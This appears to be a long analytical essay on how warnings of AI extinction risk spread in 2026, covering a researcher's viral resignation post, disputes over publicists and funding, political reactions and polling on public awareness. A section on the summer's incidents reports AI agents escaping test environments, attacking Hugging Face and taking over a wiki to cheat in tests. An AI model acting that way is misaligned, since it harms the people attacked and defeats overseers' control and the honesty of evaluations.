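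Axios reports on AI policy while OpenAI helps pay for its expansion into several American cities. When Axios published its article on the American Journalism Project deal, it disclosed this funding at the end, whereas NBC told its readers about FLI only after OpenAI complained. Disclosing the money doesn't settle whether editors should accept it at all. Tani put that question to a leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media, who declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

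## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and how his warning spread

The largest burst of coverage of AI extinction risk so far began with a post on X on 8 September 2026, in which Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, and few people outside the two companies had heard of him. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

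Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and the count later passed 170 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the figure includes people who scrolled past and counts some people several times. Even a tenth of it would be more than ten times the 1.2 million readers that ERO claimed for its first two op-eds.

### The first evening

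Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to Coxon's supporters, gives the most exact times for what happened.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:46 pm, 8 September | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes an exclusive story on the resignation |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By about 8:19 pm | Three well-known AI safety advocates have shared it |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses it |
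| By about 11 am, 9 September | A US senator has cited it |

Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but thought they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces most of the thread, including an appeal to researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions". Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

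Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower", since he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately. He leaked no documents and accused nobody of hiding an accident. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. He told CNN that current models might damage infrastructure by hacking but could not cause extinction.

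David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, asked what Coxon had actually brought forward. Amuse on X took up the question and complained that the press had treated a forecast as a disclosure. The forecast was an opinion, but Coxon had also said that senior people played down in public a fear they expressed in private. That was a factual claim, which his colleagues could confirm or deny.

### Colleagues who agreed

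Hubinger confirmed Coxon's claim within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said present models posed little risk.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers thought their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quoted him alongside the thread. Current employees with relevant jobs had backed a critic of their company under their own names, which made the warning harder to dismiss than one from an anonymous insider.

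Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Joe Benton as a third Anthropic safety researcher who supported Coxon. Benton called the account "broadly accurate", but he had left the company in late August and had been on the same British International Mathematical Olympiad team as Coxon.

The confirmation was also narrower than some coverage suggested. Coxon's date was the end of the decade, whereas Hubinger's estimate ran until about 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) later attributed the 10 percent figure to Coxon himself. Hubinger and Marks both work on AI safety, a field that attracts people who worry about AI. Their replies show that some senior people at Anthropic hold this belief, but not how many of "the people building AI" share it.

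### A newcomer with old connections

Coxon was a more surprising critic than a safety specialist would have been. He had specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining, arguing that it was dangerous for the world, but he stayed. Will DePue, a former colleague, remembered him as a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns.

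But he was not new to the idea. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and lived in London among rationalists, an online community that prizes rigorous reasoning and has long discussed AI risk. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, one of Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organisations. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel concluded that a "long-time AGI doomer" had entered the industry and then chosen his moment. The reading and the scholarship support the claim that his concern predated his job, but the claim that he chose his moment fits poorly with his three years of building models against a friend's advice.

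Coxon's finances also made him more credible. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He said he had worked there for four months. Critics disputed this, and Townhall cited a commentator who thought it was under two, but either period was shorter than the six months required for shares to vest. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a partisan account, says that he still holds equity in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction do help to sell AI, as Serazio argues, Coxon could in theory profit from his own, but this seems an unlikely motive because he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility.

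### A prepared launch

Somebody must have told *The Wall Street Journal* about the resignation in advance, because its story appeared before the thread. Sources often brief a reporter early if the story will run at an agreed time. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article on the marketing trade site ContentGrip, calls the result a "hybrid launch". Coxon controlled his own words, as an op-ed writer does, and also got independent newspaper coverage the same evening.

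Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They quickly shared his post. The first three to share it were Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a critic of the safety movement, traced the order in which people shared the post and found that the fourteenth was an employee of Coefficient Giving. Coxon told *The Washington Post* that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

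It is unlikely that three professional advocates all happened to be watching a nearly unused account at eight in the evening. Coxon says he had told people in their circle, which would be a simple explanation. Amuse on X goes further and points to funding. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. This may be relevant, but Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so it is unclear why he would plan for an employee to call the company reckless.

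The safety network probably gave the thread its start, but it cannot account for most of the audience. Early shares from accounts with large followings can help a post reach strangers, who then decide for themselves whether to pass it on. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to demand action from politicians, and Public Citizen, a consumer group whose agenda extends well beyond AI, issued its own statement.

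### The public relations firm

Sacks had been accusing the safety movement of manufacturing public distrust long before Coxon became publicly known. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires was behind a $1 billion plot. Sacks is also a party to the dispute, since he had launched his own political fund on AI by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

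In late September, Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication focused on Silicon Valley, made the charge more specific by reporting that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon while his post was spreading. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the report relied on two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. DEY. has represented Yudkowsky and advised MIRI, though its clients have also included Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics. It doesn't publicly list Coxon as a client. The claim is unconfirmed, and neither he nor the firm immediately responded to questions.

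That same day, the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." He told *The Washington Post*, more narrowly, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. His statement to the *Post* could still be true if the firm that sent the email only offered its help on Wednesday morning. His answer to Baier would be harder to defend, because the question covered the interviews as well as the post.

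RedState also relays a more serious claim, that DEY. booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm knew about the resignation before the public did. RedState gives no dates or documents for the bookings.

Paid publicity help would not show that Coxon was faking his fear. A 27-year-old with no television experience has good reason to want help from someone who knows how to handle the media when CNN, CBS and Fox News are suddenly asking for him. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" but still says the fear behind it "seems heartfelt". A publicist also could not have affected the accuracy of Hubinger's estimate.

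But people trusted Coxon partly because he seemed to be acting alone. Viewers who learn later that MIRI's publicists had arranged his interviews may feel deceived and be slower to believe the next researcher who resigns. If a firm was helping him, he could have told Baier so in one sentence and lost very little. NBC had made a similar mistake with its Tarbell fellow.

Hidden publicity also occurs outside the safety movement. Tom's Hardware reported on Acutus, an obscure news site whose automated system requested interviews under the name of a journalist who apparently did not exist. Calvin, one of the first people to share Coxon's thread, had received a request and looked into it. The evidence connecting Acutus to Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund tied to OpenAI, is also indirect. The connection is through a publicist who shared the site's articles and through one of his firm's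 clients.

### Why earlier warnings stayed smaller

More senior people had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views; Coxon's eventual total was about 28 times that. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, got roughly one million views in two days when he resigned in February 2026. Even Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 had no comparable effect.

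Lichtenberg thinks the public had changed more than the argument, and points to anger over AI data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who already resented the industry over electricity bills may have been readier to believe the worst about it. This is plausible, but disliking data centres is very different from fearing extinction, and Sharma's warning made little impression in the same month that opinion began to turn.

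Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Which post starts a cascade can depend on chance, such as which large accounts happen to share it first. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so 170 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

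Coxon's wording probably helped too. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a dispute about management. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", from AI and other things. Coxon said who might die, what might kill them and by when, and attributed the belief to the people responsible. Lambert (2026) put it more bluntly in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writing that "fear sells". This gives some support to MIRI's view that campaigners need not soften the claim, although Yudkowsky had been making it just as plainly for years with far less success. MIRI had wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who was delighted when one appeared and wished people a "Happy Coxon Day".

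### The summer's break-ins

Lambert compared the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thought events in 2026 had dried it out. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta systems then also got out of test environments and onto the internet, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the resignation. The weekend before Coxon posted, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a communally edited German website and used it to cheat in tests.

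Readers in 2023 had to imagine software disobeying the people who made it, but by September 2026 AI agents had done so several times, with named victims. None of these agents came close to killing anyone, but the incidents made one step in Coxon's argument much easier to accept.

The effect of Coxon's thread is hard to separate from that of the summer's break-ins, because there is no clean comparison. Sharma resigned before the incidents and got little attention, but his message was also vaguer. The employees' letter of July followed the Hugging Face attack but never mentioned extinction. Coxon cited the attack in his thread as a warning that might persuade rival companies to cooperate, and journalists then reported his resignation and the incidents together. When Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called for legislation, she mentioned both: "Safety researchers are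 resigning, powerful AI models are breaking out of their labs".

### Politicians and executives respond

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent on the left, cited Coxon when he invited senators to a private briefing, and arranged for Hinton to speak to Congress the following week. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a close ally of Trump, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

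Most of these politicians were already interested in AI policy, and the thread gave them at least an occasion to press for something they already wanted. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that Cruz and Sanders had each been working on AI legislation. Cruz said the thread reminded him of an interview the year before, when Elon Musk told him there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported, which would require a way to switch AI off.

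Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Within days he, Sam Altman and Musk were calling for the industry to pace its development of the most powerful AI. They had other reasons too, including the break-ins at their own companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also argued against a broad slowdown. Trump said the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

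In a post titled "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything", Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told supporters that this was the chance they had dreamed of. He wanted a global treaty to pause the most advanced AI. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* called that unlikely in the short term, because neither Washington nor Beijing seemed close to a deal. It also said Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year. The House had just begun a seven-week recess that would keep most members away from Washington until early November.

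## Whether public opinion moved, and whether the campaigns moved it

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, senators and company heads were discussing AI extinction risk in public. It is harder to tell whether ordinary people changed their minds, because pollsters have worded their questions about AI and extinction in many different ways and rarely repeated one. ERO, however, asked Americans the same question in five surveys between December 2022 and Coxon's resignation, and the share who named AI without being prompted rose from 7 to 34 percent.

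### Five surveys with one question

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) asks people to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware if any answer mentions AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. The question doesn't mention AI, so people can't be counted as aware just for agreeing with the pollster. The rule is a little generous, though, because someone who writes "computers" may be thinking of a cyberattack on a missile system.

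| Survey | Named AI | Change since the previous survey (points) | Margin of error on the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | about 4.5 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | about 5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | about 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | about 7 |

ERO had published the 34 percent figure by 19 August 2026, almost three weeks before Coxon's thread. Its samples had about 300 people each, except for 350 in April 2023. The usual formula shows how far chance alone could throw off a sample of that size:

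margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of people)

For 34 percent of 300 people, the margin of error is a little over 5 percentage points either way. The December 2025 figure has a margin of nearly 5 points. The change between the two has a margin of about 7 points, so the latest rise of 10 points is larger than chance would normally produce, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The increase between April 2023 and April 2024 is smaller than its margin, so awareness may not have grown at all that year.

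The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It does not correct for ERO's use of Prolific, whose participants differ from the public, and a larger sample from Prolific would have the same bias. A constant bias would distort the level of awareness more than the trend. But if people on Prolific follow technology news more closely than others do, their awareness may also have risen faster.

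Barten acknowledges these weaknesses. In a post about the December 2025 survey, written under the name Otto, he called the method rough, noted that some participants gave careless or contradictory answers, and doubted that the 24 percent meant much by itself. He also repeated the warning about the 34 percent. He trusts the direction of the series more than any single figure, which seems right.

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) miscalculated the growth in awareness when it first reported a trend, in 2023. It called the rise from 6.9 to 12.3 percent "a growth of 178 percent", but the second figure is 178 percent of the first, so the growth was 78 percent. An increase of 178 percent would have taken awareness to about 19 percent, a level that ERO's surveys did not reach until at least a year later.

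Limiting respondents to three causes also makes AI's share depend on how much they fear other things. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans but only 12 percent of Democrats chose AI from a list of possible causes of extinction. Democrats were not necessarily less worried about AI, since more than half of them used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. ERO's figure could likewise rise simply because people became less worried about pandemics, and its first survey took place when Covid was still fresh in people's minds.

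### Why the answers range from 4 to 73 percent

Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, put an open question like ERO's to a larger and better-balanced sample in *British public perception of existential risks* (2024). They asked 1,452 British adults for three likely causes of extinction and weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, region, vote and other characteristics. They estimated that 9 percent of the public would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear or similar weapons.

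A year earlier, about 17 percent of Britons had picked AI or robots from a YouGov list. Both polls allowed the same number of answers, but nearly everyone in the open survey gave three, while people choosing from the list picked about two on average, which should have made YouGov's figures lower. The figure for climate change was lower, at 38 percent, but the list nearly doubled the result for AI.

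Elsey and Moss suggest two possible explanations. People may not think of AI unprompted but find the danger plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The second explanation fits the experiments of Caviola and colleagues, in which people hesitated to warn of unlikely disasters. If it is right, part of ERO's rise could come from people who were already worried and became less embarrassed to say so. Campaigners would probably count that as a success too, since that is what they mean by widening the Overton window.

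The American figures show the opposite pattern. In August 2025, 16 percent of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list, yet four months later 24 percent of ERO's participants named it without a list. Some of the difference could come from the four months between the surveys, or from YouGov's participants again giving about two answers each. But the difference also suggests that ERO's participants think of AI more readily than the public does, and that 34 percent is too high an estimate for the country.

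Pollsters get much lower figures if they allow only one answer. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. Those who chose another cause may still have considered AI a risk. In another survey by the organisation, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent.

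Polls get the highest percentages when they ask people whether they agree with a forecast. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025 and asked how likely various predictions were to come true at some point in the future. 53 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, though only 20 percent thought it very likely. Because the question set no deadline, people could agree even if they expected it to happen long after their own deaths.

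Other answers in the same survey suggest that many people had not thought hard about it. Sixty-one percent considered it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent considered it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent called both likely. This is probably because some people choose "somewhat likely" for any forecast about AI that sounds plausible, though it is possible to reconcile the two answers.

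*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a lower figure from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. In late May and early June 2026, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The October poll surveyed all adults and used the phrase "destroy humanity", which can suggest something less than the death of every person, so the difference does not mean that Americans' fears had halved.

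### The September polls

Heavy news coverage in September 2026 prompted many polls. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon's thread. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* combined these figures to report that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. It would have been equally fair to report 37 percent, by leaving out the moderate answers, or 17 percent, by counting only people who thought destruction almost certain.

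A few days later YouGov polled 2,051 people for CBS. Most were worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in its headline that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Public First's earlier poll, which offered a pause as an option, 48 percent favoured one, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent did not know.

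Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. But people can be concerned about something they think will probably never happen, and "could potentially" includes even very unlikely outcomes. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Campaigners concerned with misaligned superintelligence mainly warn about the second danger.

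| What Americans said | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | April 2023 | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is among the likeliest causes, chosen from a list | August 2025 | 16% | YouGov |
| AI is among three possible causes, with no list | Summer 2026 | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
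| AI is likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% | YouGov |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% | The Blaze |
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The pollsters in the last three rows asked different questions, so their results cannot be read as a rise from 53 to 73 percent in a year. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, asserts that September "did move the numbers" and cites the *Politico* poll. It gives no earlier result for the same question, so readers cannot tell how many of the 63 percent already held that view in August.

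Quinnipiac repeated one question in its March and September polls, and the results changed little. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation fell between the two polls. The result suggests that six months of alarming news had not made Americans more negative about every aspect of AI. But the question covered only daily life, so the result does not rule out a shift in views about extinction.

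Longer series don't show a steady climb either. SmarterArticles notes that the Pew Research Center found 37 percent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52 percent in mid-2026, but the whole rise had happened by 2023, when Pew also measured 52 percent. In April 2023, 46 percent of the 20,810 Americans YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A later YouGov survey asked the same question about "a technology" in general, and 41 percent were concerned. Since AI is a technology, the second figure should be at least as high as any figure for AI, though people don't always answer so logically.

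More Americans now think of AI without prompting when someone mentions human extinction. The evidence that more Americans agree AI could cause extinction is much weaker, largely because agreement was already high when pollsters first asked.

### Few voters put AI first

One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's December result thought that if a quarter of the public named AI, the work of raising awareness was nearly done. Barten was more cautious, and thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. People can also be aware of a risk without giving it much weight, and politicians tend to respond to issues that decide votes.

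Jain's poll measured both whether voters thought extinction likely and whether they listed AI among their two most important issues. Only 6 percent listed AI. Roughly 2 percent listed it and thought extinction likely, compared with 25 percent who thought extinction likely but did not list it. Most of the voters who listed AI must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a person limited to two issues might have ranked AI third. Voters also can't express a view about AI through their vote unless the candidates offer different policies on it. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022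 once it happened.

Some advocates make the same diagnosis. 80,000 Hours told supporters that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, and that "what’s missing is that it isn’t yet extremely important to them". It thinks the American government would need to treat AI as one of its top two or three priorities to stop a race to superintelligence. If so, another campaign to win agreement would mostly seek what the movement already has. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages for the harder task of getting people to act, and extinction came last of six themes.

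Jain's 6 percent figure predates the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so the share may be higher now. But polling around the November 2026 midterms showed no sign that AI had overtaken older concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war in Iran topped Gallup's pre-election poll. An Associated Press survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

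SmarterArticles uses weaker evidence for the same point. It notes that AI was not among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, and concludes that people had not volunteered it. But Gallup supplied the list, so respondents could not have chosen AI. The blog's other example, a London protest in February 2026, is better. About 300 people joined the march, which PauseAI held with a group called Pull the Plug and described as the largest AI safety protest so far. Most people who care about an issue never march for it, so the small turnout is also a poor measure of opinion, but it does show how few people were willing to march.

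Data centres are the only part of the subject that clearly became an election issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

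Most voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed a local data centre, so the two attitudes go together to some extent. But Talking Points Memo describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as distinct kinds of hostility to AI, and a politician elected for opposing data centres has no mandate for a treaty on superintelligence.

### What could have raised awareness

Many things besides the campaigns could explain why more people name AI in ERO's surveys. ChatGPT introduced millions of people to AI. Later models became more capable, and some of them got out of control. Company heads also issued warnings, and reporters covered all of this as news. ERO's dates help a little in choosing between these explanations.

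| Between surveys | Rise (points) | Events the campaigners did not arrange | What campaigners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 5 | ChatGPT spreads and OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The pause letter and two articles in *TIME* |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | The CAIS statement |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 9 | Reasoning models appear and a teenager's suicide makes news | Yudkowsky and Soares's book and FLI's superintelligence statement |
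| December 2025 to summer 2026 | 10 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | FLI's $8 million of advertising and MIRI's promotion of *The AI Doc* |

Every period contains both kinds of event, so no row isolates the campaigns' effect. ERO itself attributed the first rise to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80 percent of participants in each group had heard of by April 2023. But the pause letter and Yudkowsky's call for air strikes had appeared only weeks before and could also have contributed.

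The second row is the most awkward for campaigners because it covers the year of the CAIS statement, yet awareness rose by only 3 points. Given the margin of error, the real change could have been between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 8. The figures are consistent with a moderate effect, but they do not show that the movement's most successful statement made any lasting difference to what comes into people's minds.

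The latest rise is too large for op-eds alone to explain. Coppock and colleagues estimated that a very successful op-ed might move national opinion by about 0.02 percentage points. At that rate, a ten-point rise would take 500 such op-eds, each persuading different people, and ERO has published about 40 articles in total. Television adverts, popular videos and bestselling books reach far more people, so this calculation does not rule them out as a cause.

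Comparing the Netherlands with the United States does not show whether ERO's op-eds raised awareness. In December 2022, after ERO had been placing op-eds in Dutch newspapers for more than a year, 11 percent of its Dutch participants named AI, against 7 percent of Americans. With about 200 Dutch and 300 American participants, that 4-point gap is within the margin of error. Even if the gap was real, the two countries differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute it to a handful of articles.

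Barten attributed the rise in 2026 to better AI and the summer's incidents. His explanation is a guess, but it is more believable because he had every reason to credit campaigns like his own instead.

The causes also depend on each other. A reporter who hears that AI agents have broken into a company can write about poor computer security. If she has read Yudkowsky or can call someone at MIRI, she may write instead about machines that disobey their makers. In that case neither the break-in nor the campaign would have produced the article alone, so its effect can't meaningfully be split into, say, 70 percent from one and 30 percent from the other. A more useful question is how much awareness would have risen if the same incidents had happened and nobody had campaigned, but answering it would take an experiment.

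### A coin toss for the news

In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, a 2017 paper in *Science*, the political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White showed how to run an experiment on the effects of news coverage. These effects are usually hard to measure because editors cover a subject when something has happened, and people would have talked about it anyway. The researchers got round this by persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose when some articles appeared.

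Small groups of these outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject the researchers approved, within a broad area of policy such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in that area. They then chose at random which week would have the articles, and used the other for comparison. An unexpected event in one of the weeks could distort a single comparison. Over many repetitions, such events should affect both kinds of week about equally, so a consistent difference between them can be attributed to the articles.

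Over a week, the articles added about 13,000 Twitter posts about the whole policy area, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. The average day that week had about 9 percent more posts than usual. This is a surprisingly large effect for a few articles in small outlets, and it gives campaigners some reason to believe that earned media can start a national conversation.

However, the study mainly measured how much people talked, and a post on Twitter may attack the article that prompted it. Small outlets writing about immigration also had an advantage, because almost everyone already had an opinion on the subject. The results don't show how many readers would remember an unfamiliar danger a month later.

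Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on coverage of AI extinction risk. Outlets would have to be willing to hold back an article for a week, which is reasonable for a feature about alignment research but impossible for news such as Coxon's resignation. The experiment would also need far larger surveys than ERO can afford. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 34 to 36 percent, researchers would have to question about 9,000 people in the weeks with articles and another 9,000 in the weeks without. That total is 60 times the size of ERO's latest sample, though they could build it up over many pairs of weeks.

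The effect of advertising would be easier to test, because campaigners decide where it runs. FLI could have shown its films about teachers and first dates in a randomly chosen half of American cities, then asked people in both halves ERO's question before showing the films everywhere else. The same surveys could have asked people to name their most important issues, to test whether the films raised salience as well as awareness.
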